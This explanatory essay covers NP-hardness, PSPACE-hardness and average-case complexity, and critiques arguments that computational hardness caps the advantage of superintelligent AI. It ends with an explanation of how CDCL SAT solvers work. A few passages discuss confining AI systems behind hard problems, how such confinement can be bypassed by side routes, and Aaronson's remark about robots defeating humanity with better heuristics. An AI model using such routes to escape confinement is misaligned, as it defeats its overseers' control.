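# What NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness do and do not imply about the limits of intelligence

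## What NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness mean

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how those needs grow as the problem gets larger. NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness are two of its central terms. Since the early 1970s, researchers have proved that a great many tasks that seem to require intelligence, such as scheduling, planning, route-finding and playing board games, are NP-hard or PSPACE-hard. Both terms have exact definitions, which establish less than the word "hard" suggests. Those definitions are the starting point for judging whether the proofs show, as some writers conclude, that no agent, however intelligent, could do such tasks much better than people do.

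### One small formula

The standard example is a logic puzzle. In one version, there are four statements, w, x, y and z, each of which may be true or false. The task is to determine whether some choice of true and false makes all four of these lines true at once.

- w or x or y
- not-w or x or not-y
- w or not-x or z
- not-w or not-y or not-z

The formula, with other letters, comes from *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the official description of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize. Each line is a clause, and a clause is true when at least one of its three parts is. If w is true, the first and third lines hold whatever the other values are. The other two lines then reduce to "x or not-y" and "not-y or not-z", which are both true if y is false. So the answer is yes, and x and z can be anything. Nine of the sixteen possible assignments work.

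This one formula is an instance. The problem called 3-SAT is the infinite family of all such formulas, of every length, each with a yes-or-no answer. An infinite family of this kind is called a decision problem. For any single formula, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer instantly, so only the family can be difficult in the theorists' sense. Input size is the number of symbols needed to write an instance down, though for formulas people often just count the variables.

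People usually want a solution, not just a yes-or-no answer, and finding one is a search problem. For 3-SAT, this is only slightly harder than answering the yes-or-no question. Cook points out that any method for answering that question can also be used to find a satisfying assignment. One sets w to true and asks whether the formula still has a solution. If it does, w stays true, and otherwise w is set to false. The same step is then repeated for x and each remaining variable, so one question per variable is enough. Optimisation problems can also be turned into yes-or-no questions. "What is the shortest tour of these cities?" becomes "Is there a tour no longer than k?", and repeating the question with different values of k narrows down the shortest length.

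### P and NP

Trying every assignment always works eventually, but the number of assignments doubles with each new variable. Four variables give 16 assignments, and a hundred give about 10^30. A computer that tested a billion assignments a second would take about 40 trillion years to test them all. Is there a method that avoids this growth?

Theorists usually measure a program's running time by its worst case, the largest number of steps it takes on any input of size n. A program runs in polynomial time if there is a fixed number k such that its worst case never exceeds n^k + k for any n. P is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time program solves. It includes integer arithmetic and finding the shortest path through a network.

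Aaronson (2017), in the survey *P ?= NP*, gives two reasons for drawing the line at polynomial time, which can look arbitrary. First, a polynomial-time program that calls another one as a subroutine a fixed number of times still runs in polynomial time. Second, whether a problem is in P does not depend on the kind of computer or the programming language, at least among ordinary digital machines.

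NP is the class of decision problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the proof is a satisfying assignment. To check "w true, y false", for example, substitute those values into the formula above and confirm that each of the four lines is true. In general, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking program and a fixed k such that an input s is a yes-instance exactly when the program accepts s together with some string c of at most |s|^k symbols. Theorists call c a certificate or a witness.

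No-answers differ from yes-answers because nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that every assignment fails for a large formula, and the usual conjecture is that there isn't one. In a small formula, the contradiction can be plain. Aaronson gives an unsatisfiable example that amounts to four conditions on three statements: at least one is true, at least one is false, the first agrees with the second, and the second agrees with the third.

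NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older definition. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, warns against the common belief that it stands for "non-polynomial". Membership in NP limits how hard a problem can be, but the problem may still be easy. Every problem in P, such as recognising palindromes, is also in NP, because a checker that can work out the answer unaided may ignore the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, so that whenever a program can check solutions in polynomial time, some program can also find them in polynomial time.

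### Reductions, hardness and completeness

Theorists define hardness by comparing problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time program that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer.

Let A be the problem of deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The corresponding 3-SAT formula uses three statements for each country ("it is red", "it is green", "it is blue") and a clause that requires at least one of them to be true. For each border, three more clauses forbid the two neighbours from being both red, both green or both blue. One such clause is "France is not red or Spain is not red", and repeating one part gives it the three parts that 3-SAT requires. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the map has a colouring, and its length grows only linearly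 with the number of countries and borders. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore give a fast method for colouring maps with three colours.

The translation above shows only that colouring is no harder than 3-SAT. Showing that colouring is hard requires the opposite translation, which turns arbitrary formulas into colouring puzzles.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Cook proved in 1971 that 3-SAT is NP-complete, so all of the infinitely many problems in NP reduce to it. Leonid Levin independently found much the same result. The proof uses a formula to describe the run of a computer. For inputs of a given size, a checking program amounts to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, and the formula gives each gate its own variable. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, the clauses "a or not-c", "b or not-c", and "not-a or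 not-b or c" force c to agree with the inputs. A last clause requires the circuit's final output to be true. The unknown certificate is a set of free variables, so the formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some certificate would pass the check. Aaronson remarks that this is where the three in 3-SAT comes from, since a gate has two inputs and one output. With two parts per clause, the problem is 2-SAT, which is in P.

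This first result made later proofs much easier, because reductions can be chained. Translating 3-SAT into a new problem is enough to prove that problem NP-hard. Richard Karp did this for twenty more problems in 1972, and the list now runs into the thousands. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for all of them. These results are proven, and they would still hold if P turned out to equal NP.

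### PSPACE and games for two

PSPACE is the class of decision problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can reuse memory, unlike time. It can write down one assignment, test it, erase it and write the next, so it can search all 2^n assignments while storing only one at a time. The same method works for the certificates of any problem in NP, so PSPACE contains all of NP.

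A game is the easiest way to see what else PSPACE contains. Ann wants Cook's formula to come out true and Ben wants it false. Ann chooses the value of x, then Ben chooses w, then Ann chooses y, then Ben chooses z. Ann can be sure of winning if she makes x false and then gives y the opposite value to whatever Ben chose for w. If she makes x true instead, Ben can win by making w false and later z false, so that the third line fails. In logical terms, there exists an x such that for every w there exists a y such that for every z the formula is true. Theorists write this as ∃x ∀w ∃y ∀z in front of the formula and call the result a quantified formula. Ordinary 3-SAT is the version in which Ann chooses all the values.

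In solitaire, a single assignment proves that Ann can win. Against Ben, she needs a plan with a reply to everything he might do, and if Ben makes k moves, the plan may have 2^k branches. So there is no obvious short certificate, and no obvious reason for the problem to be in NP. Aaronson makes the same point about chess, where a proof that White wins would have to cover every line of play by Black. Solving the problem still takes only a modest amount of memory, because a program can follow one line of play at a time and record which options it has tried at each move.

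PSPACE-hard and PSPACE-complete have the same definitions as NP-hard and NP-complete, with PSPACE in place of NP. Deciding who wins such games, for quantified formulas of every length, is PSPACE-complete by a textbook theorem. Because PSPACE includes NP, every PSPACE-hard problem is also NP-hard.

### What is proved and what is conjecture

EXPTIME contains the decision problems that some program solves within 2^p(n) steps, for some polynomial p. It includes all of PSPACE because a program with p(n) bits of memory has at most 2^p(n) possible states. If the program is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. The classes therefore nest as P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME.

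Only the two ends of this chain are known to be different. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in the 1960s that P does not equal EXPTIME. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, under which, roughly, programs with substantially more time can solve problems that they could not solve with less. The proof adapts Alan Turing's argument about the halting problem. The problem of deciding whether a given program halts within 2^n steps when run on its own text is in EXPTIME, because one can run the program for that long and see. Suppose that some program A could solve this problem in polynomial time. Then one could write a program B that takes the text of any program, runs A on it, and runs forever if A answers "halts" but stops if A answers "does not halt". Now suppose B is given its own text. If A answers that B will halt in time, B runs forever. If A answers that it won't, B stops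 after polynomially many steps, which for large n is far fewer than 2^n. A is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

This requires no unproven assumptions, and related arguments give unconditional lower bounds for some natural problems. Cook's example is Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the integers with addition but no multiplication. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any program that decides its statements must take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Nobody has a comparable proof of intractability for 3-SAT.

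Since the ends of the chain differ, at least one of its three inclusions must be strict, but it is not known which. Whether P equals NP is an open question, and so is whether P equals PSPACE. If P differs from NP, it also differs from PSPACE, but P could differ from PSPACE even if it equalled NP. An argument that starts from a PSPACE-hard problem therefore needs only the weaker assumption that P differs from PSPACE.

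Most specialists expect P and NP to differ. In William Gasarch's polls, respondents favoured that view by 61 to 9 in 2002 and by 126 to 9 in 2012. Aaronson's favourite argument for it is that researchers have proved thousands of problems NP-complete and thousands of others to be in P, without finding a single problem that is both, which would prove the classes equal. Problems in the two groups are often very similar, such as 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, and 2-SAT, which is in P. This is decent evidence by the standards of the empirical sciences, but it isn't a proof, and Donald Knuth has said he believes P equals NP.

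### What hardness gives if P differs from NP

If P and NP differ, as Aaronson puts it, then for every program M and every polynomial p, there is a 3-SAT input on which M either gives the wrong answer or takes more than p(n) steps, where n is the length of the input. The order of the quantifiers matters because the input may depend on both M and p.

If P ≠ NP, every algorithm that solves an NP-hard problem correctly on all inputs exceeds any given polynomial time bound on infinitely many of them. To see why, suppose a correct program for 3-SAT exceeded a polynomial bound p on only finitely many inputs. The longest of those runs takes some fixed number of steps. Adding that number to p gives a polynomial bound that the program never exceeds, so 3-SAT would be in P. Reductions extend the conclusion to every other NP-hard problem. The same holds for PSPACE-hard problems if P ≠ PSPACE. Under the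 same assumptions, an algorithm that stays within a polynomial bound must make infinitely many mistakes, since otherwise one could fix it by adding a table of the right answers.

Different algorithms for a problem outside P can be slow on different inputs, but they also share some hard inputs. Lynch (1975), in *On Reducibility to Complex or Sparse Sets*, proved that any computable problem outside P has one infinite set of inputs on which every correct algorithm's running time exceeds every polynomial, with finitely many exceptions for each algorithm and polynomial. The proof goes through all possible inputs in order, checking each against a slowly growing list of programs. It removes any program that quickly gives a wrong answer, and it keeps an input if none of the remaining programs on the list can solve it quickly. The construction doesn't limit how far apart the kept inputs are, so they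 could be extremely rare.

The statement also doesn't identify any particular input as hard. It can't, because a program can store the answers for any finite set of inputs, just as "print yes" can handle a single formula. Nor does it specify the input size at which an algorithm becomes slow. An algorithm could be fast on every formula short enough for anyone ever to write down, and the statement would still be true of it.

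Worst-case hardness does not imply that hard inputs are common. Cook notes that even if P ≠ NP, every NP problem might have a polynomial-time algorithm that works on "most" inputs. Average-case complexity theory studies this possibility. Lipton (2009), in *Is P=NP an Ill Posed Problem?*, suggests that satisfiability might need exponential time at some input lengths and only polynomial time at infinitely many others.

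### Why "NP-hard" never meant "proved to take exponential time"

Hardness also leaves open how slow the slow runs are, because exceeding every polynomial is a much weaker condition than growing exponentially. Lipton asks what it would mean if satisfiability actually took n^(log log log n) time, which eventually overtakes any polynomial. With logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 2.1 when n is a million, and it reaches 3 only when n is 2^256, or roughly 10^77. A proof that satisfiability needs this much time and no more would show that P ≠ NP, as most people expect, but it would hardly show that the problem is intractable.

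Even careful writers conflate NP-hardness with needing exponential time. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (Broersma, Stepney and Wendin, 2017) sorts solvable problems into easy ones, which take polynomial time, and hard ones, which take at least exponential time, and then describes NP-hard problems as ones that "take exponential resources". That fairly describes the best algorithms then available for many such problems, but nobody has proved that NP-complete problems need more than polynomial time. The two-way sorting also leaves out running times such as n^(log n), which grow faster than every polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n.

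The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the number of variables. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, and it is false, as Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation did not settle P versus NP.

3-SAT is NP-complete, but it can be solved without trying all 2^n assignments to its n variables. *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, lecture notes by Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), begins with a simple improvement. A clause with three variables rules out one of the eight ways of setting them, so a program can branch on the other seven, simplify the formula and repeat. This reduces the number of steps from 2^n to about 1.91^n, ignoring polynomial factors. A randomised method that Uwe Schöning published in 1999 starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips a variable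 in a clause that fails. With enough restarts, it needs about (4/3)^n steps. For a hundred variables, 2^n is about 10^30 and (4/3)^n is about 3 × 10^12.

A recent journal article claimed to prove that satisfiability requires at least 2^(δn) time for every constant δ between 0 and 1, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the argument relies on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for satisfiability.

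## The argument from hardness to a limit on intelligence

Hardness results leave a lot open, but several writers have used them to argue that intelligence has limits, mostly in reply to a prediction about machines. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers called this runaway improvement the technological singularity, and a mind far beyond the human level a superintelligence. The reply is that if most worthwhile problems are computationally hard, even a superintelligence would soon get stuck on them, much as people do.

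### What its proponents claim

The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes the argument in a single paragraph of *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), as the last of six against runaway growth. He writes that even exponential improvement in machines is no match for computational complexity. Suppose a problem with n variables takes 2^n steps and machines double in speed every two years. Then every two years they can handle one more variable in the same time. If a program tries every order of visiting n cities, the number of steps grows even faster. Handling 21 cities in the time it took to handle 20 requires a machine 21 times as fast, which takes almost nine years of doubling.

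Walsh grants that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that much of AI consists of heuristics, methods that often work well but are not guaranteed to. But heuristics have limits too, and he expects there to be classes of problems that "even a super-human intelligence cannot solve well, even approximately".

Walsh's conclusion is modest. In the same paper, he predicted that machines would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years, and denied only that they would then improve exponentially. He thought that intelligence probably has a limit, but saw no reason to think that the limit is either close to human intelligence or far above it.

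Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, made a sharper claim. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, considered programs that rewrite their own code to become more intelligent. If classes such as P and NP differ, he argued, some problems will always remain only approximately solvable, and better solutions will come from "additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". On this view a brilliant agent has no advantage over a dull one with the same computer. Yampolskiy added that self-improvement runs into hard problems of its own. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had proved that dividing one's thinking time among several problems is NP-complete, and that choosing a limited number of steps of thought or inquiry to find out what state the world is in is PSPACE-hard. (Iris van Rooij and colleagues have since made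 a related argument about building human-like machines in the first place.)

The claim about hardware does not follow from P ≠ NP, and the history of 3-SAT counts against it. A machine that can take a trillion steps can solve formulas of about 40 variables by trying every assignment. Schöning's random method is a better algorithm that needs only about (4/3)^n steps. With it, the same machine can solve formulas of about 96 variables, if one ignores polynomial factors.

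*The Exponential Time Refutation*, by Lance Fortnow, reports a more dramatic case, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation means that for every constant c above zero, some algorithm solves large 3-SAT formulas with n variables in fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Such algorithms may be useless at practical sizes, but here too the improvement comes from a better method, not a bigger machine.

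Yampolskiy did not think hardness rules out superintelligence. The 2015 paper concludes that we are probably very far from the upper limits. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), a reply to Walsh, quotes the sentence about hardware again. It then argues that a machine can count as superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, which no program can solve, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

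In *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, Nathan Myhrvold (2018), a technologist formerly at Microsoft, used hardness to reassure people about their jobs. He recalls the human "computers" who did NASA's calculations in the 1960s. Machines took over the arithmetic, but NASA now employs far more programmers and mathematicians than it ever employed human computers, because faster machines made harder calculations possible. Theorists know that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, he argues, so he sees no end to employing people to extend what computers can do.

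But the theorems apply to people too. Myhrvold believes the brain is a biological machine. If an ordinary computer could simulate that machine without much slowdown, then a problem that is intractable for computers is also intractable for brains, and its difficulty is no reason to hire a person instead of buying another computer. Myhrvold may be right about jobs, but the history of NASA supports his claim and complexity theory does not. He also expects machines to be smarter than people one day, though in 2018 he did not think that day was in sight.

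Keith Adams makes a more ambitious proposal in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), published on an investor's website. He objects that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or compute bounds on it, because the word has no technical definition. Hardness does have one, and he wants arguments about the power of AI to rest on it. He argues that intractable problems surround people and would surround a superintelligence in the same way. He also suggests using hard problems to confine AI systems, as cryptographers use them to protect secrets.

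Both halves of this argument are open to dispute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind report on how AI might pass from human level to superintelligence. It uses a formal measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simple ones. No one can compute the score exactly, and it may not capture what people mean by "intelligence", but researchers have proved theorems about the agent that maximises it. Adams describes a hard problem as one that we have strong grounds to doubt any computational entity can solve efficiently, but omits the qualifier "on every input". The omission matters because the Legg-Hutter score is an average, so an agent could fail on the worst inputs of every NP-hard problem and still score far above another agent that fails on the same inputs.

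### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Gwern Branwen did so in order to attack it. Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* draws on Myhrvold and on a growth model by the writer Ramez Naam, and fills in the steps that they leave out. Here is a shorter version:

1. The tasks that matter to an agent are instances of hard problems.
2. Agents can solve hard problems only at small sizes.
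3. So an agent far stronger than people can solve only slightly larger cases than they can.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards do not accumulate into a large advantage.

The conclusion is that an agent far more intelligent than people would gain little by it.

Branwen's version has eight steps, and the first five are close to these. The sixth applies them to an AI that has become the best agent in the world. The seventh is that if each AI has only small long-term effects, then all AIs together do as well, and the eighth is the conclusion. The shorter version covers agents of any kind, so it needs no separate step for AI. It also treats having many copies of an agent as one way small rewards might accumulate, so premise 5 covers Branwen's seventh step.

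The one substantive difference is that Branwen's first two steps concern tasks "in difficult complexity classes, such as NP or NP-hard", and state that any task in NP or a higher class is solvable only at small sizes. NP includes all the easy problems in P, so membership in NP is not evidence of difficulty. The argument could succeed only if it started from NP-hardness or PSPACE-hardness.

Walsh and Adams defend something like premises 1 and 2, and Yampolskiy's remark about hardware is close to premise 3. None of the people above argues for premise 4 or 5, but the argument needs both to connect computation to how much an agent gains.

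### The assumptions behind the premises

Many everyday tasks support premise 1, that the tasks that matter are instances of hard problems. The blog post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* lists wedding seating, exam timetables, packing a suitcase and running errands, each of which resembles a well-known NP-hard problem. Ten errands can be done in more than three million different orders, and fifteen in more than a trillion.

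Premise 1 requires more than a resemblance between the task and the formal problem. The formalisation must be faithful, meaning that nobody can do the task without solving the formal problem. In the knapsack problem, the formal version of packing, the items and the size of the bag are fixed, but a traveller can buy another bag. Branwen gives an example from computer security. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped the private cables between data centres and obtained encryption keys through legal orders, none of which requires solving the mathematical problem on which the encryption rests. The example also counts against Adams's idea of confining AI behind hard problems, which works only if there is no way around them.

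Even with a faithful formalisation, premise 1 establishes very little, because hard problems have easy instances. The four-line formula in the previous section, for example, is an instance of 3-SAT that a patient child could solve. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2, that agents can solve hard problems only at small sizes.

Premise 2 depends on typical hardness, meaning that the inputs an agent meets must be about as difficult as the worst ones of their size. Even an easy problem like sorting a list shows how far typical and worst-case difficulty can differ. In the worst case, the number of steps grows as n² for Quicksort and only as n log n for merge sort, but Quicksort is usually faster, as Branwen points out. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), by the philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo, describes how NP-hardness came to count as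 sufficient grounds for calling a problem intractable. It keeps the qualification that the problems in question were believed to be intractable "in the general case". People who use the result to argue about intelligence often drop those words.

Premise 2 also holds only if an exact answer is needed. Suppose a map application offers a three-hour route for the day's errands. Finding out whether a faster route exists may take enormous computation, but someone who only wants to get the errands done can start driving. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that even if P ≠ NP, a particular instance of an NP-hard problem may contain some regularity that makes it easy, or an approximate answer may be enough.

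Walsh's remark that heuristics have limits partly answers these objections. For some problems, even a rough solution is hard to guarantee, so giving up exactness does not always help. This weakens the objection about exactness but not the one about typical inputs, because a guarantee must cover every input, including the worst.

According to premise 3, an agent far stronger than people can solve only slightly larger cases. This is the most intuitive part of the argument. If each extra variable doubles the running time, a machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more variables, for example 60 instead of 40. Whether that difference is slight depends on the size of the formulas people need to solve. Both machines can solve formulas with 30 variables, and neither can solve formulas with 200. With 50 variables, the faster machine solves every formula and the slower one runs out of time.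 Premise 3 therefore depends on an assumption about which sizes matter. The theorems do not provide that assumption, because they describe how running time grows as inputs get larger without limit.

The figure of 20 variables also depends on the growth rate, which NP-hardness does not determine. If the algorithm takes (4/3)^n steps, the same million-fold speed-up adds about 48 variables. If the number of steps grows only as n³ on the inputs that come up in practice, the faster machine can handle inputs a hundred times as large.

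All of these figures also assume that both agents use the same method, which is odd when one of them is supposed to be far more intelligent. Branwen quotes Aaronson's remark that, to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than our own imperfect ones, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time.

Premises 4 and 5 are not about computation, and no theorem in complexity theory connects the size of a solved instance to the reward for solving it. Branwen disputes premise 4, that slightly larger cases bring slightly greater rewards, by observing that a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company whose profit is a few per cent of its revenue also gains a lot by removing the last one or two per cent of waste from its routes.

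Premise 5 denies that such gains accumulate. Branwen's counterexample is a chess match between Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of about 2882 and Komodo, the leading program of 2016, rated 3358. The usual formula gives the program an expected score of 0.94 per game. If one treats that as its chance of winning each game, it wins a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Over many decisions, a modest advantage on each one can become a near certainty. Software can also accumulate gains through copying. A person needs fifteen years or more of training to become a champion at the board game Go, whereas anyone with the files can copy a champion program onto another computer.

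These examples are mostly competitive, and premises 4 and 5 seem more plausible outside competition. An errand route that is 2% shorter saves only a few minutes. Some tasks also have a ceiling. Yampolskiy mentions checkers, which researchers have solved, so no future player can improve on perfect play. Deciding whether small improvements have only small effects requires evidence about the particular task, whether it involves markets, games or wars. The hardness of the underlying problem contributes little to the answer.

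### Limits on every agent and small gains for superhuman ones

One version of the argument needs almost none of these assumptions. Treat an agent and all its tools as a single program. If P ≠ NP, then for any polynomial time limit there is a 3-SAT formula that this program gets wrong or fails to solve in time. This holds for a person with a pencil, a university or a superintelligence, provided that an ordinary computer could simulate them without much slowdown.

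The conclusion that no agent is good at everything does not even require P ≠ NP. It also follows from Fischer and Rabin's lower bound for Presburger arithmetic, which does not depend on a conjecture. Rabin used that result in 1974 to argue that theorem-proving programs faced an inherent obstacle, as Dean and Naibo recall in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*.

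People who take superintelligence seriously generally accept this. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and that complexity theory sets some of its limits. By their standard, it would also have to outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. Most of their report is about how AI might reach that level, so they evidently see no conflict between it and the limits. Branwen concludes that hardness shows, at most, that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. Even the blogger who listed the everyday NP-hard problems mostly agreed with Branwen when readers objected, and claimed only "a soft limit in some circumstances".

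The claim that superhuman agents would gain little is much stronger. Edward Moore Geist comes close to it in *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), a critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Geist writes that by the 1980s AI researchers had found limitations which show that there will always be diminishing returns to extra processing power and data. He thinks these limitations don't rule out human-level AI but will probably prevent the sudden emergence of an unstoppable superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom admits a perfect reasoner would need more computation than any physical computer could provide, and complains that the superintelligences in the book come uncomfortably close to that ideal.

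It is hard to see why diminishing returns would let machines reach the human level but keep them from going far beyond it. The definitions of NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness do not make human ability a special point on the scale. We also cannot infer how far people fall short of perfect reasoning from the fact that it is out of reach. Geist also argues that an AI system's power comes more from its knowledge than from its reasoning. This may be a better reason to doubt a sudden leap, but it does not depend on hardness.

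The weak claim is that every agent fails on some problems. The strong claim is that all sufficiently capable agents do about equally well on the tasks that matter. Suppose that one agent can solve every 3-SAT formula with up to 50 variables, and another can solve every formula with up to 50,000. Both fail on larger formulas, so the weak claim is true of both, as is Adams's remark that AI systems will find themselves boxed in by hard problems, just as people do. But the second agent can still solve formulas with a thousand times as many variables as the first can.

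## Worst-case hardness and typical instances

Premise 2, that agents can solve hard problems only at small sizes, holds only if typical inputs are about as hard as the worst ones. The essay *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* describes how people often mistakenly assume this, concluding that they should give up on every instance of a problem once they learn it is NP-hard.

Deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match is an NP-complete problem, but it can be easy for typical maps. An abstract map can be made by tossing a coin for every pair of countries and counting the two as neighbours if the coin lands heads. The first dozen or so countries will very probably include four that all border one another, and three colours are not enough for those four. The most obvious method colours one country at a time and backs up when it gets stuck. Herbert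 Wilf calculated in 1984 that this method goes through about 197 partial colourings on average before it has the answer, whether the map has a hundred countries or a million.

Wilf's result shows that "typical" has no definite meaning until we specify the distribution of inputs. The result has little practical use, because nobody needs to colour maps like these.

### Hardness on average

Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity in the 1980s. Its basic object is the distributional problem, a decision problem together with a probability distribution over the inputs of each size. Theorists usually require that some polynomial-time program can generate inputs with those probabilities. Otherwise the distribution could favor hard inputs that would take an unrealistic amount of computation to find.

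A program's expected running time can be polynomial on one machine and exponential on another, so the existence of a program with polynomial expected running time is a poor test of whether such a problem is easy on average. Suppose a program takes n² steps on almost every input and 2^n steps on one input in every 2^n. The average is about n² + 1. On a slower machine that squares all running times, the rare input takes 2^(2n) steps and pushes the average above 2^n.

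Levin's definition avoids this. In an equivalent modern form, a distributional problem is easy on average if some program takes an input and a failure rate δ, never gives a wrong answer, outputs "don't know" on at most a fraction δ of the inputs, and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. If no such program exists, the problem is hard on average. A looser version also permits wrong answers on a fraction δ of the inputs.

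Levin found a tiling puzzle that plays the same role in average-case complexity theory as 3-SAT does in the worst-case theory. If the puzzle is easy on average, so is every problem in NP, under every distribution that a fast program can generate. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would make the puzzle hard on average.

### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds. He illustrated them with a story about a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem he can't solve. The teacher must be able to show the class a solution afterwards, so the problems are in NP.

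| World | What is true there | How the teacher fares |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good | Gauss solves anything whose answer the teacher could check |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average | The teacher can find a problem that stumps Gauss, but finding it takes about as long as solving it |
| Pessiland | NP is hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | The teacher can quickly set problems that stump Gauss, but can't solve them either |
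| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | The teacher can quickly set problems that stump Gauss and know the answers |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | The teacher can also agree on a secret with another pupil while Gauss listens |

Most cryptography needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, even on typical inputs. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) calls Pessiland "a miserable world" because it has problems that are hard on typical instances but no one-way functions to build cryptography from.

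Heuristica, the possibility that Cook mentions, is the important case for the argument about intelligence. In Heuristica, P differs from NP, but fast programs solve nearly all the instances that any efficient process produces, so premise 2 would be false for problems in NP.

Ruling out Heuristica would take a proof that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average. Nobody has such a proof for any NP-complete problem. The question was still open in mid-October 2026, when Goldberg, Hu and colleagues reviewed what was known in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*. The most direct approach would convert a worst-case instance into a batch of random-looking ones, all chosen before any is solved, and combine their answers. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed in 2003 that this cannot work for an NP-complete problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses,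 which few theorists expect. The polynomial hierarchy contains NP and games like Ann and Ben's in which the number of turns is fixed but each turn may set many variables.

The best partial result about that larger class is Shuichi Hirahara's 2021 proof that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then algorithms can solve all of them, even in the worst case, in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. That is less than 2^n but far more than any polynomial. Goldberg and colleagues prove that reducing this bound to polynomial time is equivalent to showing that a fast algorithm for one compression task would give a fast algorithm for a harder version of it. The task is to recognise strings that a short program can print quickly. They also prove that a large family of standard techniques cannot settle this question. Algorithmica remains possible too, since P versus NP was still open on 3 December,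 when Lance Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

For PSPACE, theorists have linked worst-case and average-case hardness by constructing PSPACE-complete problems for which any algorithm that succeeds on most inputs can be turned into one that succeeds on all of them. The answer to such a problem is the value of a low-degree polynomial, with arithmetic done on remainders after division by a large prime. The new algorithm finds the value at a given point by picking a random line through it and running the old algorithm on a few other points of the line. Each of those points is uniformly random on its own, so the old algorithm usually gets it right. Just as two points determine a straight line, these values determine the polynomial along the whole line, including at the given point.

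If randomised polynomial-time programs cannot solve every problem in PSPACE, some PSPACE problem is hard on average. But a typical input to that problem is a list of random numbers, and only a tiny share of such lists correspond to positions in a game. This result therefore does not establish how hard the positions that come up in play are, or the planning problems that people need to solve.

### How a modern SAT solver works

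Since theory leaves the matter open, the best evidence about typical formulas comes from trying to solve them. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, a method that dates from the late 1990s. Suppose a large formula includes these three clauses:

- not-a or not-d or e
- not-a or not-e or f
- not-d or not-e or not-f

The solver first guesses that a is true. Every clause above still has at least two undecided parts, so this forces no other variable. It guesses that b is true and then that c is true, but these variables occur only elsewhere in the formula. Next it guesses that d is true. Now the first clause can hold only if e is true, so the solver sets e to true, and the second clause then forces f to be true. Setting forced variables in this way is called propagation. But the third clause rules out d, e and f all being true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

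A simple program would change its last guess, making d false, and continue. After changing b or c, it would guess that d is true again and run into the same conflict. A CDCL solver instead traces the conflict back to its causes. The values of a and e forced f, and the values of a and d forced e, so a and d alone are enough to cause the conflict. The solver adds the clause "not-a or not-d" to the formula. It then backjumps, discarding the guesses about b and c, which had no part in the conflict, and returning to the point where only a had a value. There the new clause immediately makes d false. With forty irrelevant guesses between a and d instead of two, the simple program could run into the same conflict 2^40 times, or about a trillion.

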